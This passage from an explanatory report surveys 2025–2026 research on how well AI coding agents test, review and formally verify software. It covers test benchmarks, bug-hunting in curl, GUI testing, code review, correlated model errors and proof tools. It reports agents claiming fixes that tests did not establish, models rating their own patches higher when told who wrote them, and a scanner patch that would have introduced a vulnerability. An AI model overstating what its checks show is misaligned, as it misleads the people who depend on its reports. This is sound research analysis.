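A good mock can help catch a fault that a test of the final answer would miss. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that should retry after a timeout, up to three attempts in all. In the test, the mock bank times out once and then approves the payment. Correct code stops after the second request, while a faulty version sends a third. Both versions report that the payment succeeded, so a test of the final answer passes for both. Only an assertion that the bank received exactly two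 requests exposes the fault.

Ning and colleagues also asked models to write mocks for 165 existing test suites. Giving DeepSeek V4 Pro an agent's tools raised the share of Java tests that ran and passed from 44% to between 71% and 89%. On the Python tasks, though, its mocks' responses matched the human-written references less closely, with the score falling from 64 to about 50 out of 100. A likely reason is that the agents could see whether a test passed but had no access to the real service the mock was supposed to imitate.

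None of this shows that people test their changes better. In Hora and Robbes's data, 23% of agents' commits touched test files, compared with 13% of other commits.

To compare agents and people more carefully, Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, matched 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects. They looked for evidence that each kind of work came with a suitable check, such as a unit test for a changed function. Agents appeared to leave work unchecked less often than people for all four kinds of check, by 3 to 13 percentage points, although Dautovi and Wu had predicted the opposite.

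But the method's verdicts agreed with human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of check, below the 80% minimum the researchers had set. The two human raters barely agreed with each other either. For unit tests, which were judged by a fixed rule instead of a language model, the difference between agents and people could have been zero after adjusting for the size of the change and similar factors. I would not use these results to rank agents against people.

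### How strong are the best agents' tests?

The agents in AIDev date from 2025, and many of their users may never have asked for thorough tests. In benchmarks from October 2026, newer models are explicitly told to write thorough tests.

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents a detailed description of a command-line application, but not the program itself, and asked for a complete test suite. The benchmark has 165 real applications with an average of 74 faulty versions (mutants) each, and every mutant violates one requirement in the description. In a separate task, the models wrote the applications themselves from the same descriptions.

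| Model | Its tests that the real program passes | Mutants its tests catch | Reference tests that its own program passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

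The best models wrote good programs and mostly valid tests, but the tests missed about half of the planted faults. Often the tests covered a feature but not the combination of inputs that would expose the fault. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep can search several files at once, and one planted fault made it ignore every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 caught this fault because it tested a search of two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it searched only one.

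In another case, Opus 5 ran the right command but checked too little of the output. It had ast-grep generate a script for the Elvish command shell, then checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so the test still passed when the mutant produced a script for a different shell.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.3% at low reasoning effort to 46.5% at very high effort, while the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40. At the default setting, its test suites were only about a fifth as large as the reference suites.

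An agent's tests might catch more or fewer of its own mistakes than these scores suggest. The mutants are deliberately subtle, and 73% of them fail only one test in a reference suite that typically has 679, so a more ordinary bug might be easier to find. But a different agent planted these mutants. An agent's own mistakes may come from a misreading that its tests share, which would make them harder for it to catch.

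SpecGuardBench sets much smaller tasks, each covering a single requirement. When shown correct code, GLM-5.3 wrote fully correct checks for 62.9% of the full set of 291 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 61.9%. Claude Opus 5 led Sol on TestSuiteBench but scored 50.2% here. The faults are also hard to find, because the researchers kept only those that the projects' own tests had missed.

The agents also rejected correct code on 15% to 27% of the tasks, because their checks enforced details that the requirement did not specify. An agent working alone may respond to such a false alarm by changing code that was right.

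Agents often failed to think of the right input in TestSuiteBench, but faulty checks were the bigger problem in SpecGuardBench. When Zhong and colleagues supplied inputs known to expose the fault, roughly three quarters of the faults that Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had missed still went undetected. The results may differ because it is easier to think of relevant inputs for one requirement than for a whole application. *TestPrism* (2026) found both problems in a review of 286 failed attempts at writing tests. Half had faulty checks, 34.6% left relevant behaviour untested, and in the rest the tests did not run properly.

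### Misreading a test result

Agents often print values and inspect them instead of writing assertions to check them. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by six models from late 2025. On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files contained an average of 5 assertions and 20 statements that printed a value. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but the agent then has to judge whether the value is right.

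Writing new test files made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote them, and it solved 359 of the 500 tasks both with its usual instructions and when told to write tests. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks when told not to write test files. Those drops could be due to chance, but a real loss of about six percentage points is also possible.

A passing assertion can mislead an agent too. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces several cases in which an agent ran a test and drew the wrong conclusion from the result. One involved a Django class that passes text on to an output stream. A stream may hold text back until it is flushed, and calling the class's `flush()` method did not flush the underlying stream. A Qwen model left `flush()` as it was and instead changed `write()` to flush the stream on every call.

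The agent ran Django's own test for the bug, which writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text, and checks that the stream has been flushed. The test passed, and the agent reported that it had fixed the bug. But the pass showed only that a flush had happened at some point, and Gao found that the writes had caused it. When he cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called `flush()`, the call did not flush the stream. The agent's change also introduced a crash on outputs that accept text but have no flush method.

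This need not have been test gaming, since an honest agent could easily draw the same conclusion from the pass.

In another case, a Devstral model edited a Django function that starts commands and used a name it had not imported. Django's test runner relies on the same function, so it crashed before running either test the agent had requested. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. When Gao temporarily restored the original function so that the runner could start, both tests failed.

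These cases don't show how often leading agents make such errors, because Gao chose them for being informative and the agents used small open models. In a more controlled experiment, Gao gave two models records of test runs and asked what the runs established. The models gave 122 verdicts, all correct, but 16 of their 128 responses misreported a fact and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed.

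### What helps

A simple remedy is to write the test before the fix and check that it fails. SWT-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether models can do this. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, a model receives a bug report and succeeds if one of its tests fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. With the faulty leap-year function, a test that expects "false" for 1900 fails, as it should, while a test that expects "true" passes, which is a sign that it doesn't reproduce the reported bug. Checking for failure first works less well for new features, because any test will fail before the code exists.

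Writing such tests is still hard for models. *REAgent* (2026) counts tests as correct if they reproduce the bug and pass after the developers' fix. Asking a model directly for tests produced correct ones 13% of the time on average. A method that works from explicit requirements and revises the tests over several rounds raised the averages to between 23% and 46%, and more rounds gave better results.

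Showing agents how their tests behave on the old code also helps. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, ran agents' tests on the original buggy program and reported the results back to them. Compared with a general reminder, this reduced the share of cases in which agents finished with inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points. Evidence that distinguished the buggy program from the fixed one rose by 7.4 points, with no detectable drop in repair success. But a test that fails on the old code may not distinguish a good fix from a bad one. In Gao's flush case, Django's test failed on the old code and passed on both fixes.

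Having a different agent write the tests can prevent the copying that Konstantinou measured. Sion and April warn that this helps only if the second agent doesn't pick up the first agent's misreading from its code, notes or tests. Two agents that use the same model may also share blind spots from training.

The second agent may lose very little by not seeing the program. When Egashira and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol run the real application while it wrote tests, its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. But the agent does need a good specification. On 30 applications, replacing the benchmark's detailed description with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%, partly because the documentation left out much of the behaviour. Using several models had a smaller effect, with three models' tests together catching 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus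 5 alone.

Property-based tests state a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool then generates the inputs. This can find cases that an agent would not have thought of, but only if the faulty code breaks the rule. For instance, `is_leap` should always give the same answer for a year and the year 400 years later. The faulty function passes that test on every input, because 400 is divisible by 4. A test that every 400-year period has 97 leap years would catch the mistake. There seems to be no good measurement yet of how much property-based tests help coding agents compared with ordinary ones. The checks in SpecGuardBench also have to work for any input, and agents got them fully right at most 63% of the time.

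Feedback from mutation testing is promising because it points to a specific gap in the tests. In Sion and April's experiment, the mutant that tied the payment key to the login session showed which test was missing. Banik and colleagues cite earlier research in which such feedback improved models' assertions, though it required carefully prepared prompts. In TestSuiteBench, Opus 5 had the highest score, and for 33 of the 165 applications it planted mutants without being told to. That doesn't prove the mutants helped, because Opus 5 also wrote far more tests than Sol, which never planted mutants.

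If an agent learns that no test fails when the century rule is removed, it should add a test for 1900 and work out the expected answer from the specification. If it gets the answer by running the function instead, the test will detect later changes, but it can't show that the function was right to begin with.

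## Can models find faults by inspecting and running software?

Coding agents can also look for faults in programs they did not write. They might search finished software for bugs or judge whether a proposed change is sound. Searching is less demanding, because a search is useful if it finds some real bugs, whereas approving a change implies that nothing is wrong with it.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

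DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that used language models to find and repair vulnerabilities, or faults that affect security. The systems had to work without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find.

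DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%), up from 37% at the semi-final a year earlier, and patched 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The 86% isn't the success rate of any single system, and the announcement doesn't include a count of false reports.

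DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per scored success, which could be a patch or a correct assessment of a bug report. Seven teams were searching the same programs. The total cost was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different vulnerabilities.

DARPA then paid the finalists to try their systems on other important software. They had found 83 vulnerabilities in that software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

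### Property-based tests for Python libraries

An agent can also look for ordinary bugs with property-based tests. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had Claude Opus 4.1 do this for 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran the tests, and examined each failure before deciding whether to report it. In the numerical library NumPy, it found that a function for drawing random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones. The maintainers accepted a fix.

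The agent wrote 984 reports at a total cost of $5,474. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% were worth sending to the maintainers. With a sample this small, the true share of real bugs could be from 42% to 70%. When the model graded its own reports, 18 of the 21 with full marks were valid, so a user with little time could start with those.

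Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. This is probably a little low, because they drew the sample from the 80% of reports with the best scores and then applied the result to all reports. The same calculation gives about $17 per bug worth reporting. Neither figure includes the time people spent checking.

### Three searches of curl

The 2026 results for curl are especially useful because the software's maintainers judged the reports. curl transfers data over the internet and is part of billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes what happens to the reports.

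In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model searched curl's code and reported five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, which collects Stenberg's comments. The security company AISLE says only one became a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. The curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability as of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026.

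The largest batch, 45 reported vulnerabilities, arrived in November from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs with no significant security impact, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

| Search | Reports | What people confirmed | Cost |
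| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA final, 2025 | Not stated | 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, plus 18 others found | $359,000 |
| Python packages, 2025 | 984 | 56% valid in a sample of 50 | $5,474 |
| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability | Not stated |
| Trail of Bits on curl, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 vulnerability by 12 June | Not stated |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 other bugs | Not stated |

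The confirmation rate for OSS Scanner is 11% if one counts only vulnerabilities and 91% if one counts all real faults. The scanner was very good at finding faults in curl but poor at judging how serious they were.

The searches also show that a short list of findings doesn't mean few vulnerabilities remain. Mythos found one vulnerability in curl in May. That news prompted other researchers to look, and the next release fixed 18, a record at the time according to AISLE, whose researchers found six of them. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22 for the October release.

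### What a report costs the person who reads it

Bug-finding works as well as it does because a report can include evidence of the bug. Stenberg says that AI-written reports now often come with a good reproducer, a small program or command that triggers the problem. A maintainer can run it to check the report without trusting the model.

But a reproducer only shows what the software does, and somebody still has to know what it should do. One report from Maaz and colleagues' agent concerned the `easter()` function in a date library. The agent reasonably assumed that Easter falls on a Sunday and found years for which the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from a difference between calendar systems, though they admitted it was confusing. As with Excel's leap years, the output was easy to reproduce, and the disagreement was about the specification.

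Reports without good evidence take much more work to handle. Until early 2026, curl received many reports of faults that did not exist. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed some publicly, which helped a little. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for bug reports because there were too many bad ones.

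Stenberg says that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The difficulty now is the number of good ones. *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that the quality was higher than ever. Reports run to hundreds of lines, and many describe combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. In October the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public, partly hoping that more people would help.

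The models also don't reliably fix the faults they find. Some of OSS Scanner's suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. The one completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and an agent allowed to apply its patch without review would have introduced into curl the vulnerability the report described.

### Testing a product through its screen

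Many faults appear only when someone clicks through the finished product. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents find such faults. It contains 20 web applications, including imitations of Gmail and Notion, with 95 planted faults modelled on thousands of real bug fixes. Each agent saw only screenshots and could take up to 300 actions, such as clicking or typing. Nobody told it what to test or how the application should behave.

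Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, found 69 of the 95 faults (72.6%). The same model found only 42.1% in a simpler harness. The weakest of the seven agents found 6.3%.

Getting to the right screen was rarely the problem for Claude Code. It displayed the relevant part of the application for 90 faults, took the action that triggers the fault for 79 of them, and reported 69. The simpler agents made some revealing mistakes:

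- A converter turned 421 into CDXX, the Roman numeral for 420. An agent tried exactly this number, saw the answer and noted that the converter "works normally".
- Clicking on one contact opened a chat with someone else. The agent greeted the wrong person and carried on.
- A dialog stayed open after the user created an item. The agent assumed that the designers wanted people to be able to add several.
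- A "Create" button stopped working whenever there was text in the search box. Agents hardly ever tried the button in that state, and none of the six in the simpler harness found the fault.

In the Roman numeral case, the model failed to check something it could easily have worked out. The dialog case is harder because many applications keep such windows open on purpose, and only the specification can show whether this one is meant to.

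Repair was much easier than detection. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code the correct fault reports it had written, it fixed 67 of the 69 faults, and its other two changes were arguably valid too.

Results for Android are somewhat lower. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 508 faults in 61 applications. The best agent, again Claude Code with an Opus 5.5 model, detected 57% of the faults, and its published scores imply that about 89% of its reports were correct. Agents sometimes triggered a real fault but attributed it to clicking in the wrong place.

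Chen and colleagues also added a separate checking step to three weaker systems. The detection rate of one, Seed-1.8, rose from 41% to 71%. The checker was designed to compare the application's behaviour with written criteria based on developers' bug reports. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from having those criteria, which a user with a new product would first have to write.

False alarms were a much bigger problem for older models. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for 100 web applications built by an AI tool. GPT-5.1 did best overall, but it found only a third of the faults, and about three quarters of the failures it reported were in features that worked. The applications and scoring differ from those in the later benchmarks, so we can't tell from these results exactly how much agents have improved.

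### Reviewing a proposed change

Early research gave little reason to trust models to correct themselves. Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models criticise and then revise their own output. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that this could make answers to reasoning problems worse when the model had no outside information about what was right. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues that year found no consensus that models can reliably fix their mistakes without such information. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) summarises these studies, whose models are now several generations old.

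Criticizing their own reviews seems to help newer models find bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that was later fixed. Each model reviewed the changes both in a single pass and with repeated criticism of its own reviews. With repeated criticism, every model found more of the known bugs, by about 3 to 13 percentage points, though the smallest gains, for GPT-5.2, could be due to chance. Even with repeated criticism, the best systems found only about a third of the bugs.

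Stronger agents with access to the whole project do much better. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark at Microsoft from bugs that people had confirmed in 98 open-source projects. The agent could explore the code and run it, but was not told that the change it was reviewing contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

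Yang and colleagues report that Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because the original reviewers had missed those bugs. An agent that finds nearly two thirds of them is a valuable addition to human reviewers, even if it misses about a fifth of the bugs they catch.

The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that depend on distant parts of the code. They sometimes relied on misleading descriptions or comments. They also rarely ran code, and Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10% of its turns. On 800 further tasks from a company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can't recognise without knowing more about the project. The private code also can't have been in the models' training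 data, whereas the public bugs and their fixes might have been.

### False alarms in code review

Judging a reviewer requires knowing both how often it detects bugs and how often it objects to correct changes. The two benchmarks can't measure the second rate because every change in them contains a known bug. An agent that made five plausible complaints about every change might detect many bugs and still be useless for deciding what to merge.

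A reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. In Pereira and colleagues' study, 78% of the comments from Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A developer who judged it by its comments would greatly overrate it. OpenHands, which sells coding agents, uses a similar measure for its own review bot. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) measure the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopt. Their company also offers an agent that starts the software and tries out each change, but they give no detection rate for it.

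Evidence from real projects is less encouraging, though also hard to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous et al., 2026) compares two groups of pull requests from AIDev, the collection of agents' pull requests: those that only automated reviewers had commented on and those that only people had commented on. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests in the automated group and 68.4% of the 1,176 in the human group.

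The gap doesn't show that automated review caused projects to abandon changes. If no person comments on a pull request, a likely reason is that nobody on the project is interested in it, and it may well go unmerged whatever a bot writes. A merge also doesn't prove that the code was correct.

Chowdhury and Ferdous then looked at the 98 changes in the automated group that projects had closed without merging. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments were about something important, such as a crash, a security problem or a serious design flaw. They identified important comments partly by keywords, so a remark that `is_leap` gives the wrong answer for 1900 might have counted as noise. They also didn't analyse comments on the merged changes, so it isn't clear that noisy reviews are more common among the unmerged ones. The most frequent reviewer in this group was GitHub's security scanner, not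 a general-purpose review agent.

Some disagreement about patches is unavoidable. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which Le and colleagues had five professional developers judge each of 189 patches. All five agreed on only 118. Unless the task is unusually clear, then, a model can be expected to agree with one person's verdicts well below 100% of the time. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a judge model agreed about 90% of the time with people who had compared patches for the Linux kernel with the developers' own fixes, but most reviewers of a new change have no such fix to compare it with.

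### Do models prefer their own code?

An agent that reviews its own work might also be biased in favour of that work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated patches for SWE-bench issues from 0 to 10. They gave higher marks for correctness to their own patches than to identical patches that the researchers attributed to other models.

When models aren't told who wrote the code, the preference mostly disappears. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's in about 64% of the same pairs. When only one of two solutions included a written description of the function, Haiku picked that one 84% of the time. After differences of style were removed, no clear self-preference remained.

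This suggests that an easy precaution is to start the review in a new session and leave out the author's name. That won't remove a judge's preference for documented code. The judge might still rate the faulty `is_leap`, with a confident note that it follows the Gregorian calendar, above a correct version without a note.

### Is a second model an independent check?

People often suggest having a different model review the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 10%, and the second review has added nothing. In between, when the correlation between their misses is ρ,

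share missed by both = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

A correlation of 0.3 is enough to raise the share from 1% to 3.7%.

The agents tested in GUITAR-Bench missed many of the same faults. Claude Code found 69 of the 95 faults, while the other six agents together found 53. Of the 26 faults that Claude Code missed, 18 were also missed by all six other agents. If the agents' misses had been independent, that number would have been about 5. Adding the six agents to Claude Code therefore reduced the share of undetected faults from 27% to 19%, rather than to about 6%.

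These six agents were weaker than Claude Code, and another strong agent might have added more. Some faults are also harder to find than others, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot. But for someone relying on a second check, the effect is the same as if they did, because the faults the first model misses are mostly the hard ones.

Models that write programs also make some of the same errors. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests, written in three programming languages by models from several companies, and ran each program on a million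 random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Redundancy still helped considerably. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input on average, so voting gave only a small part of the benefit expected from multiplying their failure rates.

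Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous. Changing the model or programming language doesn't remove those ambiguities. Adding a reviewer may also not be the best use of money. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using several review agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while instructions that encouraged one agent to explore the code further improved it by up to 5.8% at 10% more cost.

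## Can machine-checked proofs establish correctness?

A second reviewer often misses the same faults as the first. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts a program only with a proof that the program meets its specification for every permitted input. Coding agents have become good at writing such proofs, but both agents and people still often get the specification wrong. When that happens, a program can do the wrong thing and still have a valid proof.

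### How a proof works

A formal specification of a function usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. A binary search, for example, has the precondition that its list is in order. The agent-written search in java-util, one of the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues ran, could miss a key if a program had added the keys in descending order. A verifier would have rejected such a program's call to the search, because no proof could show that the keys were in the right order.

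Loops need an extra step because a loop can run any number of times and a proof can't go through the rounds one by one. Whoever writes the proof states a loop invariant, a fact that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. Insertion sort, for instance, moves items one at a time from the input into a second list and puts each where it belongs. Its invariant is that the second list is in order and holds exactly the items moved so far.

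- At the start, the second list is empty, so the invariant is true.
- If it is true before a round, putting the next item in the right place keeps it true.
- At the end, every item has moved, so the second list is in order and holds exactly the items of the input.

This argument covers lists of every length. A full proof also shows that the loop ends, which it does because each round leaves one fewer item to move.

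The checker goes through the proof mechanically, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote it, or whether the model tried 500 wrong proofs first. People can therefore trust the result without trusting the author. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to check a proof, not find one.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny is a programming language that lets programmers write preconditions and postconditions next to the code. Verus adds the same ability to Rust. Both leave most of the proof to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The programmer supplies hints, mainly loop invariants.

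Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The user builds a proof in explicit steps and can see after each one what remains to be proved. Rocq, formerly called Coq, works in a similar way.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between SMT solvers and Lean. SMT solvers save work but handle only some kinds of problem, and it is often hard to tell why one has failed. Lean's proof steps are visible, which makes it easier for a model to find its mistake and try again.

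The tools also differ in what users have to trust. A small program called the kernel runs Lean's final check. Lean (2026) lists independent versions of the kernel in several languages, so people can check one proof with several kernels. Users of Dafny and Verus must also trust the solver and the software that turns programs into formulas.

### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose someone wants a verified sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in order. This Dafny program meets the specification:

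```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition, which requires that no item in the output `b` be larger than a later one. The program returns an empty list for any input. An empty list has no items out of order, so the proof is valid even though the function is useless.

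Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list, but the function could still return a list of zeros. Requiring it to contain the same values as well is better, but [1, 1, 3] would then be an acceptable answer for [3, 1, 3]. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value occurring equally often in both. In Dafny, that takes one more line:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
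```

With both postconditions, [1, 3, 3] is the only acceptable output for [3, 1, 3], and every other list of whole numbers also has exactly one. A proof that the function meets both postconditions therefore guarantees that it sorts every such list correctly, including lists nobody has tested.

A machine-checked proof that a function sorts numbers from smallest to largest doesn't guarantee that the function is fast. The function could try every rearrangement until it found one in order, which for 20 different numbers could take more than two quintillion attempts. And if the user wanted the largest number first, the function is provably wrong for any list with at least two different numbers.

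### Writing the specification, the code and the proof

An agent that produces verified software from a plain-language request has to write a specification, a program and a proof. Benchmarks often test only some of these.

VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean problems, scores code, specifications and proofs separately. In 2025 the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems and a good specification for 52.3%, but its proofs succeeded only 4.9% of the time with one attempt each. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reported in December 2025 that a system from the company Harmonic had settled 183 of the 189 proof tasks, proving 160 statements and disproving 23 by finding a counterexample. About one in eight of the statements to be proved was therefore false. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports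 a score of 100% in 2026, which the VERINA team confirmed.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) has 12,504 formal specifications, for which models write both the code and the proof. The best single models solved 68% of the Dafny tasks, 31% of the Verus tasks and 18% of the Lean tasks. The figures rise to 82%, 44% and 27% if a task counts as solved when any of nine models managed it, usually within five attempts. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% had a specification that was too weak and another 15% had one that was badly translated from its source.

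CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems by Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), requires an agent to write a specification that is provably equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, and a program that provably satisfies the hidden one. The best system in 2025 completed one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested newer agents on the benchmark, and the best completed 59.

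The main obstacle was the CLEVER benchmark itself, where Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications. The CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the requirement was expressed incorrectly in Lean, most often as "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For a sorting function, that is like requiring that "the list has at least two items and they are in order", which no program can satisfy when the input is empty. When Sosso and colleagues left out four impossible problems and let agents prove their programs against their own specifications, the best agent succeeded on 96.2% of the remaining problems. That figure depends partly on agents' judgments of which specifications were reasonable, though the researchers inspected those of the best agent.

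Whole projects are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total and a limit of 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects, and most of the other 16 had more than five specifications left to prove. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8 projects and was often still writing proofs when the time ran out.

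| Benchmark | What the agent writes | Best single system in 2025 | Best in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DafnyBench | Proof hints | 89% | 92.7% |
| VERINA | Proof | 96.8% | 100% |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proof | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161, or 96.2% with sound problems and its own specifications |
| Vero | Code and proof for a whole project | – | 27 of 43 |

The 2026 DafnyBench result comes from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026). All the 2026 results in the table predate November's strongest models, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

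### Programs that agents have verified

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an experiment with zlib, a compression library that many programs use. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert the library from C to Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. In February, work continued on a faster version with a proof that it behaves identically to the readable one.

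The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original at every compression level for any input smaller than one gibibyte. The conversion took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof, according to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026). The size limit was a by-product of how Claude built the proof, and a later version of the theorem replaced it with an adjustable maximum.

De Moura describes the human guidance only as "minimal". People did choose the library, which has a clear written standard and a ready-made test suite. The tests matter because the theorem has the same kind of gap as the first sorting specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, although they compress nothing. The theorem alone also doesn't ensure that other programs can read the compressed files.

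In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) give a much fuller account of the human share of the work. They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small, 6,657-line operating-system kernel for teaching. The project took 102 days, and agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq, or about 190 for each line of the kernel.

Their theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, no matter how the processors take turns or when the power fails. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. In one, the search program `grep` silently stopped reading when it reached a line of 1,023 bytes or more. In another, two processes running at the same time could leave a deleted file on the disk until the next restart.

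The agents succeeded under the supervision of Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who are experts in verification. The two researchers did not have to read the proofs, but they planned the whole approach, designed many of the intermediate concepts, and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. The agents were poor at choosing abstractions and at reasoning about processes that run simultaneously. Several times, an agent kept producing lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers threw the work away and started again with a more precise request.

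Agents need much less help once someone has stated exactly what to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Claude Code received one lemma at a time and wrote complete Coq proofs without human intervention. Designing a system and proving it correct is harder. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code, using models from earlier in the year, failed on five of seven well-known problems in distributed computing, where several machines have to cooperate.

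### When the specification is wrong

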